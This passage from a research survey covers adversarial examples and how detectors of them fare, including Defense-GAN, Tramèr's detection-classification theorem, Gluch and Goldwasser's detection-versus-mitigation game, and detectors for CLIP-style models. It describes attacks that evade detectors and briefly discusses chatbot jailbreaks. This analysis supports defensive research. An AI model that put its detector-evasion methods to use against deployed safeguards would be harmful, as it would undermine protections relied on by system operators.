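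Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs by minimising ‖G(z) − x‖² plus a multiple of the loss for a wrong label. On handwritten digits this succeeded every time, though the changes were on average about 46% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would return such an image unchanged and the defence would do nothing. In practice the search alters the image, which often makes the attack fail. A second attack accounted for this with the same approximation that had broken PixelDefend, and succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. Defense-GAN's remaining protection therefore came from the inaccuracy of its search, not from the manifold.

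A generator's outputs only estimate the true manifold, but a defender never has more than an estimate. Informed attackers also got past DiffPure, although it gives the classifier images from a much better generator.

An attacker can also make an adversarial example without altering an existing image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that a classifier labels differently from people. The attack uses a generator that makes an image from a desired label, such as "3", and a random code. It adjusts the code until the target classifier gives a wrong label, while keeping the code near its random starting point and requiring a separate classifier to still recognise a 3.

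The images are generated without an original to compare against, so a perturbation budget can't ensure that their intended labels are right. Instead, five paid workers labelled each image or marked it as not legitimate, and the majority decided. On real digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time. In the table, a generated image counts as a success if the majority gives it the intended label and the classifier gets it wrong. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no change within a set budget can alter the classifier's label.

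| Classifier under attack | Success of small perturbations | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first certified defence | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Digits, second certified defence | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces (male or female), adversarial training | 20.5% | 91.1% |

These results don't refute the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing images. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that generated images may also defeat defences like Defense-GAN, because such images contain no explicit perturbation to remove.

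Workers shown a generated digit and a real one picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for the first certified defence and 78.2% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. PGD images with budgets large enough to reach similar success rates were easier to spot, and workers picked them out 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. A good density model might therefore have caught some of the generated digits. Generators have improved a great deal since then, and *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses diffusion models to produce natural-looking adversarial images.

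Song and colleagues still attributed both kinds of attack to covariate shift. This is defensible, but it doesn't help a detector that judges one image at a time. Suppose a perfect generator produces images exactly as often as they occur in nature, and the classifier gets one in a hundred wrong. An attacker who submits only the misclassified images has completely changed the mix of inputs, which is a covariate shift. Yet each image could have come from the training distribution and need not be unusual. A detector would need to test a large batch to have a chance of picking up the change.

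### Can a separate model of each class notice the error?

The spheres show that a misclassified point can have normal true density. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) reply that a detector might still catch such a point. They consider class-conditional models, which estimate how likely an image is under each class and choose the class with the highest likelihood. Suppose an attack lowers a cat image's likelihood as a cat without raising its likelihood as a dog. The model's total likelihood for the image then falls, so a threshold can catch the attack even though the true density hasn't changed.

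Their own theorem limits this hope by showing that even a nearly perfect model can fail. In their example, nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a small share lies inside the ball. Class B is mostly far away, but a much smaller share of it lies in the same ball. The model describes B perfectly but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell together.

Suppose, for illustration, that the data have 3,072 dimensions and the shell is 0.01 thick. A model that spreads class A evenly then puts only about 5 in 10^14 of it inside the ball. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 members of A and 1 in a billion members of B actually lie there. The true odds that a point inside the ball belongs to A are then 100,000 to 1, but the model gives odds of about 19,000 to 1 in favour of B. Nearly every member of A lies within 0.01 of the ball, so an attacker can fool the model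 on almost half of all inputs, and each attack raises the likelihood the model assigns to the input. The model is still excellent by the usual measure of fit, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth of only about 0.001 nats.

Real models have a related weakness, because the label has almost no effect on an image's likelihood. With ten classes, a model can be 99.999% confident in the right class if the image's log-likelihood is about 20 bits higher under that class than under each of the others. But the log-likelihoods of ordinary images differ by thousands of bits, so a correctly classified picture of a cat still has a likelihood in the normal range when paired with the label "dog". Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this on test images with a version of Glow.

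They then attacked two versions of the model with the Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping that label. The figures are the shares of attacks that fooled the classifier, escaped detection and stayed within a small L2 distance (1.5 for digits and 0.13 for CIFAR-10).

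| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, aimed at the classifier | 0% and 1% | 0% and 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, aimed at both | 17% and 14% | 6% and 3% |
| Boundary, aimed at the classifier | 43% and 36% | 67% and 72% |
| Boundary, aimed at both | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

The defence fails completely on CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues traced this failure to the likelihood the model gives to blends of two real images. A blend of two digits gets a much lower likelihood than either digit, so an attack that starts from another class has to cross a region that the detector rejects. A blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs gets a higher likelihood than the photographs themselves, probably because blending smooths out detail, so the detector doesn't stop the attack.

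The 0% success rates on digits overstate the defence's strength, because an attacker can always use the version of the attack that ignores the detector, which succeeded on 43% and 36% of the digits. The weak Carlini-Wagner results on CIFAR-10 are also suspect, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not outperform one that does.

Li and colleagues used similar generative classifiers, with variational autoencoders instead of Glow. They tried three detection rules, which reject an input if its likelihood is too low, if its joint likelihood with the predicted label is too low, or if its class probabilities are unusual for that label. In the main tests, the attackers did not know about the detector. On digits, the rules caught FGSM attacks once the budget reached 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, when the changes were plainly visible. On a reduced CIFAR-10 task of aeroplanes and frogs, the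 two likelihood rules failed to detect successful attacks even at about 25 colour steps, three times the usual budget.

The generative classifiers resisted attack better than ordinary networks did, and it mostly took larger, more visible changes to fool them. Li and colleagues also tried attacking the classifier and the detector together. This lowered the detection rate but raised the classifier's accuracy, which they took as a sign that the combination was hard to beat. However, when the generative classifiers worked from pixels, they labelled fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. A version built on an ordinary network's features reached about 90%, but Tramèr and colleagues later broke it.

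### Features that really predict the label

The off-distribution view explains errors by a lack of training data, which leaves the classifier to guess. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose nearly the opposite, that classifiers fail because they have learned patterns that do predict the label. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

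average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change δ:

average of (min over δ of y · f(x + δ)) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second helps on clean images and gives an attacker something to exploit.

To show that such features exist in real data, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new label t, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as t, and stored it with that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats called dogs. When the new labels were random, a new classifier trained on this set got 63.3% of unperturbed, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

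Some of that accuracy might have come from visible features that had become slightly correlated with the new labels, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A stricter version of the experiment rules this out by relabelling images by a fixed rule, so that every cat becomes, say, a dog. The visible features then consistently point to the wrong answer, but the new classifier still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that identify real dogs.

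This doesn't account for every adversarial example. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a classifier could learn nothing useful. Researchers continue to propose other explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) is named after the idea that networks store more features than they have units.

If an altered image of a cat contains genuine signs of a dog, a detector that checks for a dog's usual features may well find them. This fits with how easily informed attackers imitated the features of another class. The combination is still abnormal, because a cat's visible shape almost never occurs together with a dog's fine patterns. Such an image can therefore have very low true probability, consistent with PixelDefend's hypothesis, even though each part of it is normal. But to detect the conflict, a detector has to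 recognise the cat without relying on the patterns that misled the classifier. A likelihood that depends mostly on fine texture, and hardly at all on the label, is badly suited to this.

### Small perturbations and new images

When perturbations are small, standard attacks usually do produce examples that lie off the training distribution. It is much less certain that every adversarial example within a small budget lies off the true manifold, because nobody can compute the true density of photographs. The best available evidence suggests that staying on the manifold makes an attack harder, but not by much. Stutz and colleagues had more trouble finding on-manifold errors, and Athalye and colleagues needed 46% larger changes when they kept to the generator's outputs. Both results come from small, simple images.

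The hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the training distribution is false for unrestricted examples if the classifier makes any mistakes on natural images. Song and colleagues' definition counts every realistic test image that a classifier gets wrong as an unrestricted adversarial example, and these images come from the same source as the training data. A classifier with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has 500 of them in the standard test set of 10,000. An attacker who can choose which images to submit can use them unaltered.

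## Is detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly?

Detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems. A detector only has to flag an altered picture of a cat, while a robust classifier has to recover the label "cat". But Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to size ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. The proof makes no assumption about where adversarial examples lie or how the detector works.

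Tramèr introduces the result with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10, which the theorem shows are equivalent apart from the computation involved. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4 colour steps. Defence B can also reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 8. Most researchers would doubt A at once, because in 2022 the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at 4 steps. They would probably be less suspicious of B, because detectors have no long-standing baseline to compare with.

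### From a detector to a classifier

Let f be a system that gives each input either a label or a rejection. It is robust on a picture x with true label y if it labels x itself correctly and, for every x̂ within distance ε of x, either returns y or rejects. Let β be the share of pictures on which it fails this test. The theorem builds a classifier g that never rejects. On an input x̂, g works as follows:

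1. If f accepts x̂, return the label f gives it.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

To see why this works, take a picture x on which f is robust, and let an attacker change it to some x̂ within ε/2. If f accepts x̂, the label must be right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality, which holds that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

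d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of the original, and since f accepted x′, it must have labelled it y. The classifier g can therefore fail at distance ε/2 only on pictures where f fails at distance ε, and these make up at most a share β of pictures. On clean pictures, g makes no more errors than f if rejections count as errors.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver gets an invalid message and knows something went wrong. Replacing it with the nearest valid message repairs one flip, since 010 becomes 000, but not two, since a 000 that arrives as 011 becomes 111. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's version, the clean picture is the message sent and the attack is the noise.

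The factor of two gives detection a real advantage. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by 12 colour steps. No classifier can be robust on both at a budget of 8 steps, because the picture halfway between them is only 6 steps from each and would need both labels. A detector can reject the halfway picture, so it faces this contradiction only when the cat and the dog are within 8 steps of each other.

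Tramèr's figures from 2022 give an idea of how doubling the attack budget affects accuracy. Under attack, a leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 85% at a budget of 2 colour steps, 79% at 4, 59% at 10 and 44% at 13.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. For each input, the detector runs the classifier and then searches within ε/2 for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the original input.

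Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on a picture x of a cat. Every input within ε/2 of x gets the label "cat", so the detector accepts x. Now an attacker moves x by up to ε to an input x̂ that the classifier calls a dog. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier calls it a cat because it is close to x, so the detector's search around x̂ can find a conflicting label and the detector rejects x̂. (Tramèr states this for any distance measure, but the step needs a halfway point to exist. It does for L2 and L∞, though not for every possible measure.)

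Turning a robust classifier into a detector this way lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean image that has a nearby input the classifier labels differently. The construction would make the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison into a detector for attacks of 16 steps that accepts and correctly labels only about 75% of clean images.

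A certified classifier makes an approximate version of this detector practical, because the detector can reject every input that the classifier fails to certify. Certification sometimes fails on safe inputs, so the approximate detector rejects more inputs than the ideal one would.

### What the construction loses and keeps

Nobody can run the classifier g as described because there are too many candidate inputs to check. With a search radius of 4 colour steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 9 settings, which gives 9^3,072 candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The detector is usually a neural network, so no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted input whenever one exists. A defender could search with gradients, as attackers do, but an attacker would then look for inputs that make that search fail.

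The classifier g needs no training data beyond what the detector used, because the construction takes the trained detector and changes only what happens after training. Tramèr's case for using the theorem in practice depends on this. As far as anyone knew in 2022, robust classifiers were limited more by data than by computing power. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that, on an artificial task with Gaussian data, a robust classifier needs more examples than an ordinary one however much computation it uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Also, g uses its unlimited computation only after training, which probably helps less than unlimited computation during training would.

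So if a detector implies a classifier far better than any known, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or their claim is wrong. Tramèr thinks the claim is much more likely to be wrong, especially because many detectors are simple statistical tests on a network's features.

The argument would weaken if heavy computation at test time greatly improved robustness. Diffusion purifiers partly test this, since they use far more computation on each picture than a classifier does. So far they haven't clearly outperformed adversarial training. NADD was less robust than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when each was judged by its worse result.

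Because the construction needs no extra data, known limits on how robust a classifier can be from a given amount of data also apply to detectors, at twice the distance. On some tasks, for example, every classifier has to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and detectors for those tasks must face a similar trade-off. (The paper gives half the distance for this example, but the theorem implies twice.)

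### Checking published detectors

Papers on detectors rarely report robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr estimated it from three numbers that many of them do report:

share of failures ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate

The system fails on a picture if it rejects the clean version, mislabels the clean version, or accepts an attacked version with a wrong label. The total number of failures is at most the sum of the counts for these three cases. If some pictures fall under more than one case, the total is smaller and the paper's implied claim is even stronger.

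A detector published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021 had a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of at most 19% on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks of size 4. The classifier's ordinary error rate was 5%. These rates add up to at most 44%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2 exists. The best classifier known to Tramèr had 10% robust accuracy at that distance.

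The same calculation applies to PixelDefend's detector, which the survey did not include. In the replication, the detector rejected 1% of clean images and missed 0.3% of PGD images at a budget of 8. The ResNet in Song and colleagues' experiments mislabelled 8% of clean images. If PGD were the worst possible attack, the combined system would have at least 90.7% robust accuracy with detection, which would imply a classifier with 90.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 4. This is almost the same as the claim of the invented defence B, so the theorem would have given a good reason to doubt the detector before anyone attacked it directly.

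Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, excluding those that reported only an AUROC. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier better than the state of the art. The table shows nine of the 14. Its last column gives the accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr had at half the distance, which is the fair comparison.

| Detector | Images | Distance | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
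|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Logit shifts under noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8 steps | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee, Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20 steps | 81% | 59% |
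| Generative classifiers (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26 steps | 80% | 44% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi) | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10 steps | 76% | 30% |

Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, two and a half times the best figure known. No theorem is needed to doubt Raghuram and colleagues' detector on MNIST, because they allowed changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Changes that large often let an attacker replace a 3 with a real 8.

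Most of these figures measure performance against attacks that took no account of the detector. It is a little unfair to read them as claims about every possible attack, though the detectors' designers often read them that way. Raghuram and colleagues did try attacks that took the detector into account, but these were probably too weak.

The check can identify implausibly strong claims, but a detector that passes it may still fail. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, with an implied accuracy of 66%, well below the 79% of the best classifier at half the distance. An informed attack had already reduced its detection rate to 0% two years before Tramèr's theorem appeared.

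### Certified detectors

With certified defences, a mathematical proof backs the reported accuracy, so weak attacks can't inflate it. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021. The classifier had 39% certified accuracy against perturbations of up to 4 colour steps, and the detector had 37% at up to 8. When these limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8 steps and the detector had 32% at 16. This is what one would expect if the option to reject inputs only doubled the distance at which a defence reaches a given accuracy.

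The match is weaker evidence for the theorem's relevance than it seems, because it involves only one classifier and one detector, at two budgets each. Tramèr also points out that the theorem means less for certified defences, where extra computation clearly helps. With unlimited time, a defender could certify any classifier on any picture by checking every permitted change, so it would be unsurprising for an infeasible classifier to have a better certificate than existing ones. Still, the certified detector is fast enough to use, and it comes within two points of what the infeasible construction would achieve.

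### The comparison with current records

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some of the claims might look less extraordinary now. On CIFAR-10 at 8 colour steps, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 66.10% robust accuracy for a 2021 model, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* ranks a 2023 model first with 71.1%. CodeSOTA's table has only three entries, however, and Bunzel's comparison of July 2026 gives a higher figure of 75.28%. Bunzel also reports 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 0.5 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4 colour steps, both for models built with a method called MeanSparse.

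The records are for different distances from those in the survey, but robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows. A record at a smaller distance is therefore a ceiling for larger ones, and this is enough to settle several cases:

| Detector | Classifier it implies | Ceiling from current records |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81% at 10 steps, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% (record at 8) |
| Generative classifiers | 80% at 13 steps, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% (record at 8) |
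| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 76% at 5 steps, ImageNet | 62.12% (record at 4) |
| Miller and colleagues | 75% at L2 1.45, CIFAR-10 | 87.28% (record at 0.5) |

The first three claims still imply classifiers better than any in Bunzel's comparison. The ceiling can't be used to judge the fourth, because the standard L2 benchmark only goes up to about a third of the required distance of 1.45. The figure to compare with at that distance is still the 30% from 2022, which is probably out of date.

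A claim that a new CIFAR-10 detector achieves more than about 75% robust accuracy with detection at 16 steps would now imply a classifier with record robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 62% at 8 steps. Under the theorem, the classifier uses the same amount of training data as the detector, so a stricter check would compare the detector only with classifiers trained on the same data, whose records may be lower.

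### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem only turns a detector into a slow classifier, so a fast detector might still exist for a task on which no fast classifier can be robust. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier takes infeasible amounts of computation, given standard assumptions in cryptography, and the theorem can't show that learning a robust detector for them is also infeasible. Tramèr doubts that classifying ordinary photographs is such a task. People presumably recognise slightly altered pictures without trouble, so some efficient process for doing it must exist. But current training methods might not find such a process as easily as they can find a detector.

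Tramèr considers it unlikely that anyone will make the construction itself efficient, at least while it depends on searching for an accepted input nearby.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which replace one block of a picture with a pattern of the attacker's choice, have no such distance. Suppose an attacker may alter one block of 5 × 5 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. The attacker may alter a block in the top left corner or one in the bottom right corner, but not both, because the smallest single block that covers both is the whole picture. The search in the construction might leave the first patch in place and add a second elsewhere, producing an input that the detector was never meant to handle.

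The theorem does not cover unrestricted adversarial examples, such as images that a generator makes from scratch, because they have no original to measure a distance from. It also does not apply to detecting out-of-distribution images. A detector may be excellent at rejecting house numbers on a CIFAR-10 system without implying anything about robust classification, unless someone claims it also catches every small change to a CIFAR-10 picture. The same holds for a detector meant only for attackers who don't know about it.

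### Detection and mitigation without a perturbation budget

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, drop the budget altogether. They describe a game with three moves. A trainer learns a model f and gives it to an attacker, while keeping some information private. The attacker, who must work within a reasonable amount of time, sends back any batch of inputs. The defender then responds in one of two ways:

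- In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch. The defence succeeds if f answers nearly all of the batch correctly or the defender flags it.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender also gives new answers. The defence succeeds if these are nearly all correct or the defender flags the batch.

In both cases the defender must rarely flag normal inputs.

They first show that a classification task has a detection defence exactly when it has a mitigation defence. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender simply repeats f's answers and adds the detector's flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the mitigated answers and flags the batch if too many of them differ from f's.

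Suppose the permitted error rate is 1%. On a normal batch, f and the mitigated answers are each wrong on at most about 2% of inputs, so they differ on at most 4%, and the defender can use 4% as the threshold. Suppose an attacked batch makes f wrong on more than 7% of inputs but stays within the threshold. The two differ wherever f is wrong and the mitigated answer is right, so this can happen on at most 4% of the batch. The mitigated answers must then be wrong on more than 3%, which is unlikely if the mitigation works. The conversion weakens the guarantees somewhat, but both constructions are fast and need no extra data.

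Several practical detectors, including feature squeezing, use this approach by comparing the classifier's answer with a second one. The guarantee holds only if the second answer is reliable under attack, and it usually isn't when it comes from classifying the input after a simple filter.

Gluch and Goldwasser's definition lets a mitigating defender flag inputs instead of answering them, whereas Tramèr's classifier must label every input. So their equivalence doesn't show how to turn a fast detector into a fast classifier that always gives a label. It looks stronger than Tramèr's only because it involves no infeasible search and no halving of the distance.

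It also doesn't show that either kind of defence exists for photographs. For simpler problems, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in 2020 that a learner that may abstain can defend against arbitrary test inputs if the rule it must learn comes from a class of limited flexibility (formally, bounded VC dimension). Their method processes inputs in large batches.

### A task where only mitigation works

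The second direction of the equivalence relies on a picture having only one correct label, so two different answers can't both be right. In a generative task, such as writing a summary, many answers are acceptable. Two good systems will almost always give different ones, so a detector that flagged every disagreement would flag nearly every input.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that this obstacle can make detection impossible even when mitigation works. They construct a generative task from digital signatures, which nobody can forge without a secret key. A question of level k contains a short proof that k different signatures of a certain message exist. A correct answer is a proof that at least k + √k (rounded down) of them exist. The proofs reveal nothing about the signatures. Each unencrypted training example supplies one new signature, so the number of these examples limits how hard a question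 a model can answer. Half of all questions are encrypted in a form that lets a model compute an encrypted answer without reading the question. Hard questions are rare, since each level is half as common as the one before.

Suppose, ignoring constant factors, that the trainer uses 10,000 examples, so the resulting model can prove the existence of up to 10,000 signatures. An attacker needs only a few examples to start. The attacker asks a level 1 question, then repeatedly submits the model's answer as the next question. After roughly 100 rounds, the attacker has a question of level 10,000, which the model can't answer because a correct answer would have to prove the existence of 10,100 signatures. The attacker encrypts this question and sends it.

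A detector can't tell the attacker's encrypted question from a normal one, even with many more examples, because the encryption hides the question's level. The defender can still mitigate the attack by collecting about 200 new signatures after the question arrives and answering it, without learning that it was unusual. An attacker with far fewer examples than the trainer can't produce a harder question, because that would require forging signatures.

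The result depends on the security of the signatures, proofs and encryption, and it covers only one very artificial task. That task is designed so that a little more data always makes a model slightly better, and so that encryption hides the property a detector would need. There is no evidence that ordinary generative tasks have this structure. But the construction does rule out a general proof that detection is possible whenever mitigation is.

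The task also bears on whether adversarial examples transfer between models. The same attack works against every model trained on 10,000 examples but fails against models trained on a few hundred more. Gluch and Goldwasser had considered the conjecture that any task vulnerable to attack is also vulnerable to an attack that transfers. The task refutes this conjecture if the attack must transfer to slightly stronger models, but doesn't settle it for models with equal resources.

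These results come from the 2025 versions of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper. The first, posted on April 28, contains the equivalence for classification and one separation, which uses a generative task where data is the limited resource. The July 10 version adds a second separation, which uses a generative task where running time is the limited resource. Both separations assume the same type of encryption, but the second replaces the assumptions about signatures and proofs with others, including that some computations can't be sped up much by running their parts in parallel.

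## Can such detectors protect vision-language models and chatbots?

Detectors can protect vision-language models and chatbots when an attack leaves something unusual in the input, such as pixel noise or a string of gibberish. They help much less against a harmful request written in ordinary language.

A vision-language model handles both images and text. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together if the image and caption match. To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the caption closest to the picture. The user can change the classes at any time by rewriting the captions, so a detector can't rely on averages for a fixed set of classes. A chatbot has no classes, because the language model behind it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word)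 at a time.

Developers train these models on enormous datasets, which they rarely publish. A defender therefore has to choose another dataset to represent normal inputs, and it will lack many kinds of input that the model handles well.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people don't usually check what goes into a chatbot, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. The only limit on length is how much text the model accepts. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its safety rules, doesn't have to be an altered version of another input. Tramèr's theorem about detectors and robust classifiers depends on a distance between the original and the altered input, so it doesn't apply here.

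### Detectors for vision-language models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies four familiar scores to the embeddings of vision-language models: distance to the nearest neighbours, local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. It compares each input with a random batch of clean images. According to the paper's theory, an attack pushes an embedding off the data manifold, which increases its average distance from clean embeddings.

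A point off the manifold is not necessarily farther from the clean points than they are from each other. Suppose clean points are spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10. A clean point at one end is on average 10 away from the others, while a point lifted 1 above the middle of the line is only about 5.2 away. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theory, and they showed very good detection when attackers were unaware of the detector. On ImageNet, with a version of CLIP and a budget of 8 colour steps, the nearest-neighbour score caught 95% of attacks on images at a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

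It did much worse on ALBEF, a model that merges the image and text embeddings in another network. When the attack targeted the merged embedding, catching 95% of attacks on ImageNet meant rejecting 94% of clean images. The score measured only the image embedding, and this attack could succeed without moving that embedding far from normal.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested informed attackers, who tried to lower the detector's score as well as mislead the model. These are the AUROCs for attacks on images from Flickr30k, a set of photographs with captions:

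| Model | Nearest neighbours, unaware | Nearest neighbours, informed | Local dimensionality, unaware | Local dimensionality, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The paper describes the method as robust to these attacks, but an AUROC of 0.51 is about chance and 0.32 is worse than chance. The better figures for local dimensionality may also be too high. Against attacks on the merged embedding, its AUROC on ALBEF rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the attacker tried to evade it. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so the rise means the evasion attempt wasn't working properly.

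Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used more of the information that CLIP provides. They wrote 70 general captions about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, and measured how well each image matched every caption. If an attack makes a ship look like a frog to CLIP, the image may still match the other captions in a way that real frogs don't. One of their measures checks whether captions with similar meanings get similar matches:

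E(x) = Σ over linked captions i, j of Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

Here sᵢ is the image's match with caption i, and Aᵢⱼ is larger when captions i and j are closer in meaning. Other numbers measure how the matches compare with those of clean images, or how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network, trained on known attacks, combines 43 such numbers into a score.

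Tests of this detector covered CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with three CLIP-style models and five attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and one that warps the image instead of changing its colours. The AUROC was at least 0.91 when the network trained on the attack it had to detect, and at least 0.90 when it trained only on PGD and faced the others. On CIFAR-10 with one of the models, the detector caught 92.85% of PGD attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. With the same model on Tiny-ImageNet, a simple confidence score did better than the detector against four of the five attacks. On STL-10 the confidence score was far weaker, with an AUROC of 0.67 under PGD compared with the detector's 0.98.

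When the attackers took the detector into account, its average AUROC fell to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. The four geometric scores did worse in the same test, with averages between 0.65 and 0.75.

### Keeping false alarms rare

Wan and Yang (2026) designed *VoteAlign* with a target false-positive rate of one in a thousand. They trained three small networks to score the outputs of CLIP's inner layers, using 8,000 clean images and versions of them attacked with PGD. Two of the networks were also trained to score attacks above the highest-scoring 1% of clean images, which cause the false alarms. VoteAlign raises an alarm only if the average of the three scores exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also flags the image. This second check removed 62% of the remaining false alarms while losing almost no detections.

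Wan and Yang set the threshold using another 50,000 normal images. They wanted at most a 5% chance that the true false-positive rate would exceed 0.1%. If they had let exactly 50 of these images (0.1%) score above the threshold, the true rate would exceed 0.1% about half the time, so their rule allows only about 38. The guarantee holds if later images come from the same distribution as the 50,000.

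They tested the result on 100,000 other ImageNet pictures and on attacks limited to 3 colour steps. In the table, APGD-DLR is a variant of PGD with a different loss, and TTP is a detector that adds a border to the image and checks how CLIP's response changes.

| Detector | False-positive rate | PGD caught | APGD-DLR caught | AutoAttack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.48% | 100% |
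| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.079% | 21.46% | 34.77% | 36.56% |
| GeoDetect variant | 0.096% | 22.31% | 12.59% | 26.65% |

The last row is another reason not to rely on near-perfect AUROCs, although it is not a direct re-test of GeoDetect. Wan and Yang adapted GeoDetect to another version of CLIP, trained it on only 256 pairs of images and used smaller perturbations.

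The choice of normal images matters just as much. With its threshold set on ImageNet photographs to target a 0.5% false alarm rate, the GeoDetect variant flagged 57% of ordinary satellite pictures. Resetting the threshold on satellite pictures reduced false alarms to 0.2%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 84% to 29%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the same 2,000 satellite pictures and caught every attack.

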